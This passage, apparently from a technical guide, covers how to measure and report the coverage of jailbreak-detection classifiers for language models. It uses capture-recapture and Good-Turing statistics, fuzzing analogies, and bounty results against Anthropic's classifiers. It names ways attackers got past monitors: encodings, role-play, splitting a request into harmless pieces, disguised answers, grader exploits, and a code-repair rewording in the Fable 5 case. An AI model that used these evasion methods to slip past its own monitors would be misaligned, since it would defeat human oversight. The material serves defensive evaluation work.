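This estimate assumes that a technique found by one team is no easier for the other team to find than any other technique. Teams that read the same papers are both likely to find the published techniques, so their results overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 techniques, 40 published and 60 obscure, and each team has a 60% chance of finding each published technique and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team finds 24 published techniques and 6 obscure ones, and the teams have 15 in common. The estimate is then 30 × 30 / 15 = 60 techniques. The company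 would think that 15 were still unknown when the real number was 55.

Dividing the work between teams causes the opposite error. If one team concentrates on encodings and the other on role-play, few attacks will appear on both lists, even if together the teams have found nearly every attack.

With more than two teams or participants, developers can use a version of the lower bound that Chao published in 1987. They first count how many participants found each technique. If 50 people take part, and 20 techniques have exactly one finder and 10 have exactly two, the bound is (49/50) × 20² / (2 × 10), or about 20 unseen techniques. Chao and Colwell explain that it remains a lower bound when some techniques are easier to find than others.

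Counting participants also prevents repeat submissions from making a rare technique look common. People who find a successful trick tend to submit it again with small changes. If every participant submitted each technique at least twice, counting attacks would give an f₁ of 0 and an estimated missing mass of 0%, however many techniques remained unseen.

### No misses in 300 attempts

Developers can also estimate the miss rate without sorting attacks into techniques. If the monitor's miss rate is p, the probability that it catches 300 independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so after 300 attacks without a miss, the developers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. The 95% upper limit after n attacks without a miss is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000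 attacks without a miss.

If the monitor had caught all 500 recorded attacks, the rule would give an upper limit of 0.6%, well below the 3% missing mass. These figures are compatible because the monitor can catch a technique that is new to the developers.

The limit applies only to attacks from the same source as the test. If the developers draw 300 attacks from a generator that never produces ciphers, the result provides no evidence about ciphers. Rewordings of one request don't count as independent attacks. If the 300 attacks were 30 requests in ten versions each, the limit could be as high as 9.5%.

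### Sorting errors and changing attacks

The missing mass and the number of unseen techniques both depend on how finely developers sort attacks. If they sort the 500 records into the seven broad families in Giarrusso and colleagues' taxonomy, every family will probably appear many times, and the estimated missing mass will be 0% even if people are still inventing new kinds of obfuscation. If they instead treat every wording as a separate technique, each of the 500 will appear once and the estimate will be 100%.

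*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) deals with this problem when estimating how much new material a language model would produce if sampled further. Its method groups outputs by wording, so paraphrases can count as different outputs. The paper therefore treats its estimates of missing mass as upper bounds.

Inconsistent sorting also distorts the estimate. If a tagger invents a different new name for each of 10 of the 500 attacks, the count gains ten false techniques that each appear once, and the estimated missing mass rises from 3% to 5%. Developers should decide what counts as a separate technique before they count, then report how the estimate changes with coarser and finer sorting.

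Even if every attack is sorted correctly, the estimate applies only to the next attack from the same mix. The mix changes when someone publishes a new jailbreak, or when the company retrains its monitor and attackers abandon methods that no longer work. Developers can look for such changes by checking an estimate from older records against newer ones. Suppose ten techniques appear exactly once in the first 250 attacks, so the estimated missing mass is 4%. About four of the next 100 attacks should use a technique absent from the first 250. If 15 do, the mix has probably changed or the records were not independent.

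### Residual risk in software fuzzing

Software testers have tried these estimators on *fuzzers*, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to try to crash it. A fuzzer may run for weeks without finding a crash, and its users want to know the *residual risk*, the probability that the next input would cause one.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposed treating each input as an animal and each route through the program's code as a species. The first input to cause a crash counts as a new species, so the missing mass is an upper limit on the residual risk. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes using the Good-Turing estimate in the same way when a campaign has found no errors.

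Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. The run found no crashes.

| Time | Inputs | Routes seen once | Routes seen twice | Estimated chance that the next input takes a new route | Estimated share of routes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 70 | 7 in a million | 77.6% |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 42 | 0.8 in a million | 97.9% |

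The time since the last discovery was much less informative. At the 12-hour mark, the last discovery was about 18 minutes old, and at the 24-hour mark it was 31 seconds old, even though new routes had become much rarer. A company that judges its monitor by the time since anyone last found a new jailbreak could be misled in the same way.

Böhme's results also show that Chao's lower bound can be too high when its assumptions fail. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 routes and the formula implied a total of about 6,370. After a week, the estimated total was 5,408, and AFL had found 5,392 of them. The early estimate was probably too high because AFL does not draw its inputs independently. It saves inputs that reach new code and modifies them further. Böhme also notes that the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate from its starting files. Similarly, tests on generated attacks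 apply only to attacks the generator can write.

Saving successful inputs can also make the missing mass look too small. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias*. As the fuzzer builds on its discoveries, its chance of finding a particular error rises, but the standard estimators assume it stays constant. They found that these estimators substantially underestimate the risk, and that a tester might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reduce it to the intended level. Red teamers also adapt, building on whatever nearly succeeded.

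*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) studies an error in the opposite direction. One input can enter an unexplored part of a program and reach a thousand new pieces of code. In the paper's example, the 100th input does this and raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate becomes 1,021 / 100 = 10.21. This estimates how many new pieces the next input will reach, and it can't be a probability because it is above 1.

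Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that run at least one piece of code seen only once. The illustration has three such inputs, so the estimate is 3%. They compared the two methods on eight real programs, running each program 20 times with inputs that did not depend on earlier results. The new method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's, although the improvement ranged from 5% on one program to 98% on another. They also adapted the method to fuzzers that build on what they have already found, and it reduced the error there by up to a factor of ten.

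The same correction is useful when red-team participants find several techniques each. In the example with 50 participants, 20 techniques had only one finder, so the next participant should find 20/50 = 0.4 new techniques on average. But if eight of the participants found all 20 between them, the chance that the next participant finds anything new is about 8/50, or 16%.

### A small missing mass and a persistent attacker

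If attacks arrive at random, a missing mass of 3% means that each one has a 3% chance of using an unlisted technique. An attacker can try repeatedly, and the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts uses an unlisted technique is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95%. Reducing that probability to 5% would require a missing mass of about 0.05%, which corresponds to only one technique appearing exactly once in about 2,000 records.

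An attacker who searches deliberately needs fewer attempts. Suppose the attacker recognises 90% of the familiar attacks and skips them. Unlisted techniques then make up 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.097), or 24%, of the remaining attempts, and the attacker needs only about 11 attempts for a 95% chance of trying at least one unlisted technique.

The monitor may still catch an attack that uses an unlisted technique. If it catches 80% of such attacks, each random attempt has a 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.6% chance of getting past it with an unlisted technique. The chance of at least one success is then 45% after 100 attempts and 95% after 500. Retraining the monitor without some of the known techniques, as described earlier, gives a rough estimate of its catch rate on unlisted ones.

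The missing mass also weights each technique by how often people have used it, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. A technique that has never appeared because it takes a week to develop adds almost nothing to the missing mass. But once somebody has developed it, they can use it on every request or publish it.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

A count of attack techniques leaves out how close each failed attack came to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. The paper calls the probability of a harmful answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*.

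Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a power law for large n:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

They estimate C and k from the ten prompts with the highest probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to larger n. For example, suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in ten thousand for n = 1,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in n, it will be 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would then have about a 1.7% chance of getting a harmful answer each time someone tried it.

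To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer because doing so takes much less computation than generating many answers and checking each one.

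The power-law forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. The simpler method was also more likely to give false reassurance, underestimating the risk in 72% of cases compared with 34% for the power law. In a smaller experiment that generated real answers and searched them for a key term, the power-law method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

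Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to plan automated red teaming, choosing between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from a more expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. The forecasts' accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses related statistics in software testing to predict the largest difference in resource use that a fuzzer would find if it kept running. Developers could try the same approach on a monitor by rewording each attack many times and recording the share of versions that the monitor misses. They would then fit the curve to the highest shares.

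Such a forecast would still depend on future attacks coming from the same source as the test. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they had measured. They studied only attackers who do not adapt, and they note that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. The forecast can therefore help a company plan for a larger number of similar attacks, but not for an attacker who finds a new technique.

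## What attackers found in monitors that had been tested

Anthropic paid people to attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers and published the results, including the failures. These results are an unusually detailed public record of what people try when they can change their methods freely.

### From clean results to a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues reported encouraging results for two different monitors when they published their method. Bounty hunters spent over 3,000 hours attacking a strict early prototype and found no universal jailbreak. A later monitor blocked over 95% of automated attacks, in tests that included styles held out of training, but the bounty hunters never attacked it.

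The bounty programme set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got answers to all of them. Participants knew how the system worked. An automated grader compared each answer with those of an unguarded model, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as many points. None of the 113 reports contained answers that counted for all ten questions, though nine did for more than six. The hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in over 30.

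The participants who submitted the best reports mostly exploited the grader. Some asked a milder question whose answer shared details with the harmful answer, and others obtained very long answers that scored points through length. None of the successful attacks used well-known jailbreaks that work on unguarded models. Participants had strong reason to try those early, so their absence is good evidence that the prototype could stop familiar styles of attack. An apparent universal jailbreak in one report resulted from a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

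In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's announcement, 339 participants got past at least one question, and they spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak. Another of the four used a technique that Anthropic considered borderline, partly because it worked on the last question only when the participant supplied parts of the answer. The most successful strategies were familiar, such as encoding text, role-play and replacing harmful words with harmless ones.

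Conditions in the demonstration favoured the attackers. They learned from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real weapon-maker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have retrained them or investigated people who repeatedly triggered them.

The universal jailbreak found in the demonstration is consistent with the bounty finding none. By the rule of three, finding none in 3,000 hours gives a 95% upper limit of about one per 1,000 hours, and the demonstration produced one in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 3,000 hours of attacks would have a 44% chance of finding none. A few thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists, even before allowing for the prototype's stricter threshold.

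### The 2026 redesign

In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that could get past separate input and output classifiers. In one, the attacker scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, harmless-looking text. In the other, the model disguised its answer, sometimes so well that only someone who had read the request could tell what it meant. The output classifier received only the answer, so in those cases it lacked the information it needed, however varied its training data.

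Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still generating it. They took a classifier trained in the usual way on inputs and applied it to the whole exchange. This suggests that some of the gap came from what the monitor could read rather than from what its training data contained. The comparison isn't clean, because the new classifier was larger than the old output classifier and guarded a different model.

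They then built two cheaper versions and had people attack those too. The table counts *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Queries from attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
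| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Activation probe, then an exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

The first redesign seems to have halved the rate of vulnerabilities, but only two were found in the exchange classifier, so chance could explain the difference. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the 921,000 queries in the first two rows. If both systems were equally vulnerable, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being found there, and the chance of finding two or fewer there would be about 25% (a one-sided p-value). The 95% interval for the old rate divided by the new one runs from about 0.5 to 19. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take about 2.2 million queries per system.

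Attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three redesigned systems combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the original (one-sided p ≈ 0.045). This is better evidence that the redesigns helped, but Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the bounty terms partway through. The calculation also assumes that queries are independent, although one person may send thousands while refining a single idea.

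The time attackers needed is just as hard to interpret. Four attacks got the original system to answer all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The one high-risk attack on the final system took 30 hours.

Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in either of the last two systems. But expert red teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the system with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether a bounty programme finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part and what tools they have.

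### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to a commercial AI model because of a disagreement about what a monitor should block. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. It gave selected organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* quotes the company as saying that a bounty programme had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing".

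Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The security expert Katie Moussouris read their report at Anthropic's request and describes it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code with known or planted security flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

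*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company then cut off all its customers to make sure it complied. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

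Herrera and Nolan report that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The order cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

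Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the government's export control agency, later denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said at a congressional hearing that it was based on the government's own assessment of the risk of the model spreading (S&P Global, 2026). This suggests that officials were worried about the model's abilities as a whole, not only about the flaws in Amazon's report.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because the flaws were relatively simple and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports further tests in which several less capable models found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

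Moussouris wrote that the behaviour was "not a guardrail bypass", because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repairs. Willison (2026) quotes an article in *The Atlantic* in which Moussouris calls it "the model working as intended" and says Anthropic is not paying her. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

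Anthropic called the request a "borderline case", in which a user had reached a task that the classifiers were supposed to block as a precaution, so it wasn't quite claiming that they had worked as intended. Its tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the tests don't show whether the same rewording would also have led Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only it could find, which would have been a stronger reason for the government's concern.

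The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. This widened the *safety margin*, the probably harmless requests that a company blocks to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. Anthropic had already set a larger margin for Fable 5 at launch than for any earlier model. In July, Moussouris objected that "trigger-happy guardrails" were still stopping defenders.

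### Four categories of use

After the redeployment, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block. The list divides requests into four categories. Two cover *dual-use* work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
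| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a company's defences by breaking in, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, analysing malware | Allow |

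The Amazon finding involves at least three of these categories. Repairing a known flaw is benign, finding a flaw that other models can find is low-risk, and writing an exploit is high-risk. Moussouris describes the resulting scripts as tests of the repairs, while Anthropic says one output demonstrated an exploit. If they are describing the same kind of output, its category depends on its expected use.

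The same request can also change risk category over time. Finding a particular flaw is high-risk when only one model can do it and low-risk once other models can too. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks also depends on what else is available to attackers. Its first criterion is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and a jailbreak that adds nothing rates zero. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before anyone could detect it would have rated as severe, but one that reveals it today would rate zero because every scanner already finds it.

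The company has since changed which work it permits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the next version may look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Partly because of this change, its classifiers produce 60% fewer false alarms. Developers who kept the old labels would train the new monitor to block work the company now permits, even if their data covered every combination on the list.

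### What caused each gap

The findings have at least five kinds of cause. A training set can lack a whole factor, a value of a factor, or a combination of listed values. People can also disagree about whether a request is harmful, or the monitor may not receive the information it needs. Anthropic has not published enough detail to establish the cause in every case, so some causes in the table are inferences.

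| Finding | Likely cause | Could a covering array have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar disguises in the public demonstration | Possibly a missing combination; in some cases, an output classifier that could not read the request | Possibly |
| Very long prompts, in Google DeepMind's own tests of its probes | Missing value | Only if the developers had listed long prompts |
| A request divided into harmless-looking pieces | Missing factor | Only after someone had added the factor |
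| An answer that makes sense only beside the request | Information the monitor did not receive | No |
| Milder questions and very long answers in the first bounty programme | Disputed boundary between harmful and harmless answers | No |
| Repairing code instead of reviewing it, on Fable 5 | Disputed boundary | No |

Dividing a request into pieces should be its own factor, because an attacker can do it in any language and on any topic. A developer using the six-factor example could have covered all 278 pairs without including one such attack. The input classifier received all the pieces, so better training data might have helped. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became easier to detect once the model began its answer, because the reassembled text resembled the codes that their classifiers could already block.

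A covering array could have included the coding request in the Fable 5 case, but the developers would still have had to decide how to label it. If they had added a factor for the kind of task, with review and repair as two of its values, the array would have included examples of repairing insecure code. Many of those examples would be benign under the categories that Anthropic later published, so training on them would have led the monitor to allow the request that caused the dispute.

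Two other reported failures fit none of the five causes. The extra 128 tokens in the first bounty programme came from software that failed to act on the output classifier's flag. In the second case, a separate jailbreak of Fable 5 that a researcher publicly claimed in June 2026, it is disputed whether anything got past the monitor. Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek* that, according to Anthropic, some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Developers who add reported attacks to their data should first check which model produced the output and whether it was harmful.

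None of these cases is a confirmed example of a missing combination, the only cause that a covering array directly prevents. Such gaps are not necessarily rare, though. Sharma and colleagues combined translations, paraphrases and jailbreak styles when they generated their training data, which may have closed many gaps before anyone attacked the system and left attackers to look for other weaknesses.

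### Do adaptive attackers make coverage worthless?

The record suggests an argument against measuring coverage at all:

- An attacker can learn from the monitor's responses and adjust the attack.
- Every monitor misses some attacks, whatever its training data contain.
- An attacker who keeps adjusting will find one of those attacks at an affordable cost.
- The successful attack will still draw useful help from the model.
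- Covering more kinds of attack therefore changes which attack succeeds, but not whether one does.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper, argues that defences should be tested against attackers who adapt to them, because tests on fixed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

**Learning from the monitor.** Attackers can usually tell whether a monitor has blocked them, which is enough to guide a search. They have more trouble telling whether an answer is correct, and the bounty programme and public demonstration gave participants much more help with this than a real attacker would get. Companies can also limit how long someone can keep learning. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Its stated strategy was to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to detect those that succeeded. A search that sets off the monitor thousands of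 times from one account should be easy to notice, though an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts.

The evidence that gaps exist is strong. Attackers found at least one high-risk vulnerability in each of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. A persistent attacker needs only one gap, even if the estimated missing mass is small.

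Better coverage could help most by making vulnerabilities harder to find. If a monitor already catches the familiar styles of attack, an attacker has to spend time looking for something else. The number of queries per vulnerability rose from 53,000 for the original classifiers to 198,000 for the final system, although these figures are uncertain and design changes probably explain much of the difference. Sharma and colleagues provide more direct evidence that coverage helps, since their classifiers generally caught more attacks when trained on more kinds of transformation.

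Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 conversations from red teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. The test is demanding because it holds out entire red teamers, not just attack styles, but the attacks were fixed in advance.

In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, reported results from an adaptive automated attack called *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which searches for text that gets past a classifier without access to the classifier's internals. They ran it against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, then tested the jailbreaks it found on 25 harmful biology requests. Between 92% and 100% of the requests got through, depending on the model. The two experiments used different systems and measures, so the rates aren't directly comparable,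 but the gap is too large to dismiss. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic, so they presumably didn't have to worry about account bans during the search.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak also matters less if attackers share what they find. One skilled person may spend a hundred hours on a universal jailbreak that thousands of others can copy in a minute. Anthropic's draft severity scale therefore rates how easily someone could obtain a technique separately from how much work it takes to use. A company can reduce this risk by finding and blocking the technique quickly, but a reworded version may still work.

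Disguising a request can make a model worse at answering it. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard multiple-choice science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly when they asked normally, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer. If every successful attack lowered accuracy this much, a monitor that forced attackers to use elaborate disguises would be useful even when it missed the attacks.

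Zhu and colleagues found that this protection is shrinking. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. The least capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. The most capable, Claude Opus 4.6 using its maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%, and the automated attack reduced its accuracy by only 2%. Versions of the attack that got past the classifier more easily did no more damage to the answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise companies that are arguing a model is safe to release not to count on jailbreaks making it much less capable.

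Their method somewhat overestimates how much of the model's performance attackers retain, because it reports the best result from ten ways of asking the questions for each jailbreak, and a real attacker would not know in advance which way works best. The losses were also larger on tasks that needed more reasoning. In an early experiment, jailbreaks reduced performance on a longer, agentic task by an average of 40%. Attackers who need help with long projects may therefore still get worse help, but multiple-choice questions can't measure how much worse.

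Even if all four premises hold for the most capable attackers, better coverage can still stop other attackers. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bounty programme. About 14% succeeded when the model had only its own safety training, and 0.5% succeeded when it also had both classifiers. This fairly measures protection against people who reuse old attacks, but not against people who write new ones for the current monitor.

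Partial protection can also matter a lot when a project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the project has ten independent steps and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of getting ten detailed answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. At 92% per step, it would be about 43%. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can do better, because the same technique tends to work at every step.

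## Writing a coverage claim and keeping it current

After auditing the training data and testing the monitor, a company may have to summarise the results for customers, regulators or an outside auditor. This summary, called a *coverage claim*, is useful only if the auditor can tell exactly what the company measured and could repeat the measurement.

Companies have no agreed format for coverage claims. The nearest precedent is *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard developed with 23 experts for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends breaking safeguard results down by category of risk and reporting false alarms alongside them. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute,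 advises developers to first state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they are considering and what they are assuming.

### A complete claim and a weak one

The table contains a claim for the six-factor example, with invented numbers. The last column lists what an auditor would not know if the company had written only "98% coverage".

| Item | Complete claim | Unknown from "98% coverage" |
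|---|---|---|
| System | Monitor 3.2, a probe, on the standard version of the assistant; 0.1% false alarms on ordinary traffic | Which monitor, model and threshold |
| Factor list | Version 4, September 1, 2026; 6 factors, 26 values, no forbidden combinations | What the 98% is a share of |
| Coverage | Pairs (t = 2): 278 of 278, or 100%. Triples (t = 3): 1,533 of 1,564, or 98%. All 31 missing triples include encoded English | The strength, and where the gaps are |
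| Tagging error | 12 of 400 rendering tags wrong (3%); a person read every example of any triple with fewer than ten | Whether the counted combinations are really there |
| Examples | 60,000 attacks and 60,000 harmless near-neighbours; at least 40 attacks for every pair | Whether a pair has one example or thousands |
| Misses on listed kinds | 100 of 2,500 new attacks (4%); for role-plays in rarely written languages, 22 of 100 (22%) | Whether the monitor detects what the data contain |
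| Misses on held-out values | Median 15% after retraining without each value in turn; 48% for encoded English | How the monitor handles unfamiliar attacks |
| Independent attacks | Of 200, 14 did not fit the list and 18 contained a missing triple | Whether the list resembles what people do |
| Missing mass | 3% (95% interval 1% to 5%), from 500 recorded attacks | How often to expect a new technique |
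| Outside red teaming | 40 people, 1,200 hours, no universal jailbreak | Whether anyone tried to defeat the monitor |
| Excluded | Images, audio, requests spread over several conversations, customers with reduced safeguards | Everything outside the list |

Both claims describe the same data, and "98% coverage" is true of the triples. The company could also truthfully have written "100% coverage" by counting pairs. A customer couldn't learn from either number that the training set has only 142 of the 173 triples (82%) that include encoded English. A customer might also take 98% to mean that the monitor misses 2% of attacks, but it misses 4% of the listed kinds and 22% of one pair.

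The details also let an auditor check how much the evidence supports. For example, if testers found universal jailbreaks at the rate seen in Anthropic's public demonstration, a 1,200-hour test would find none about 72% of the time, so finding none in that time is weak evidence that none exist.

The auditor also has to know what is in each test set, as Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows. The report describes protections for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In it, "coverage" means the share of biology queries that the classifiers block, based on either the prompt or the answer. The classifiers blocked 64.6% of one public set of questions, 72.3% of another, and 100% of the queries from an internal trial about planning an attack. Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the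 public sets, because they leave out the most dangerous questions, and a classifier that blocked all of them might be blocking too much.

The same report gives a block rate of 99.7% on about 10,000 disguised requests. These were all versions of 25 questions, so the result is much better evidence of how well the classifiers handle disguises than of the range of biology they cover.

The claim also has to name the version of the product. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that an evaluation result describes one model with particular instructions, tools and safeguards, and that changing any of these can change the result. One model can have several sets of safeguards at once. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals, with classifiers that block less than the standard ones.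 A miss rate measured on the standard product would not apply to any of these tiers.

A full list of missing combinations would help attackers, so the company can give the list to the auditor and publish only the totals. Anthropic similarly removed sensitive details from its safeguards report before publishing it.

### Weighting combinations by harm

The 98% in the example is calculated as if every missing triple were equally important, although some could lead to far more harm than others. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which scores a jailbreak on four axes, offers one way to weight them. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

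| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Nothing new | Work at the level of an expert |
| Breadth | On how many tasks or targets does it work? | A single software flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | A lot of skill and labour | The model does most of the work |
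| Discoverability | How easily can attackers obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Anthropic adds the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix is available, but they can't lower it.

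The scale rates jailbreaks that people have already found, so developers would have to adapt it to rate combinations in advance. They can estimate capability gain from the topic and the form of output, since working attack code usually helps an attacker more than an explanation. They can estimate breadth by trying the same disguise on many tasks. The other two axes depend on the technique, so developers can't score them until someone finds one.

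Severity weights can change which problem looks most urgent. Suppose the monitor misses 20 requests for attack code and 180 requests for explanations of attacks, which the developers rate at levels 4 and 1 respectively. By count, explanations are the bigger problem. If each level is four times as serious as the last, a level 4 miss counts as much as 4³ = 64 level 1 misses, so the weighted totals are 1,280 for code and 180 for explanations, and code should come first. If each level is only twice as serious, the totals are 160 and 180, and explanations should come first. The draft gives the multiplier only as "several times", so developers should state the one they used and check whether another would change their priorities.

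The developers can use the same weights to calculate coverage, dividing the total weight of the combinations in the training set by the total weight of all valid combinations. If there are 100 valid combinations and the training set lacks only one, which has a weight of 64 while the rest each have a weight of 1, unweighted coverage is 99% but weighted coverage is 99/163, or about 61%.

The weights need a date as well, because a combination's capability gain falls as other tools catch up.

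### Repairing the monitor after a new attack

After the developers confirm a reported attack, they tag it using the current factor list. The right fix depends on why the monitor missed the attack.

| What the developers find | Repair | Pairs added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| The training data lack one of its combinations | Generate varied examples of that combination and similar ones | 0 |
| It fits none of the values of a factor | Add a value, such as a sixth form of request | 21 |
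| It has an unlisted property that could occur with any existing value | Add a factor, such as whether the request is divided into pieces | 52 |
| All its combinations are present, but the monitor still misses it | Compare it with similar attacks the monitor catches, then add examples or split a value | Depends on the cause |
| People disagree about whether it is harmful | Settle the policy, then relabel the data | 0 |
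| The monitor did not receive the information it needed | Change what the monitor reads | 0 |

Adding either the sixth form of request or the divided-request factor leaves some pairs missing. Six new attacks, one for each topic, are enough to include each of those pairs once, but the monitor will need many more examples than that, along with matching harmless conversations.

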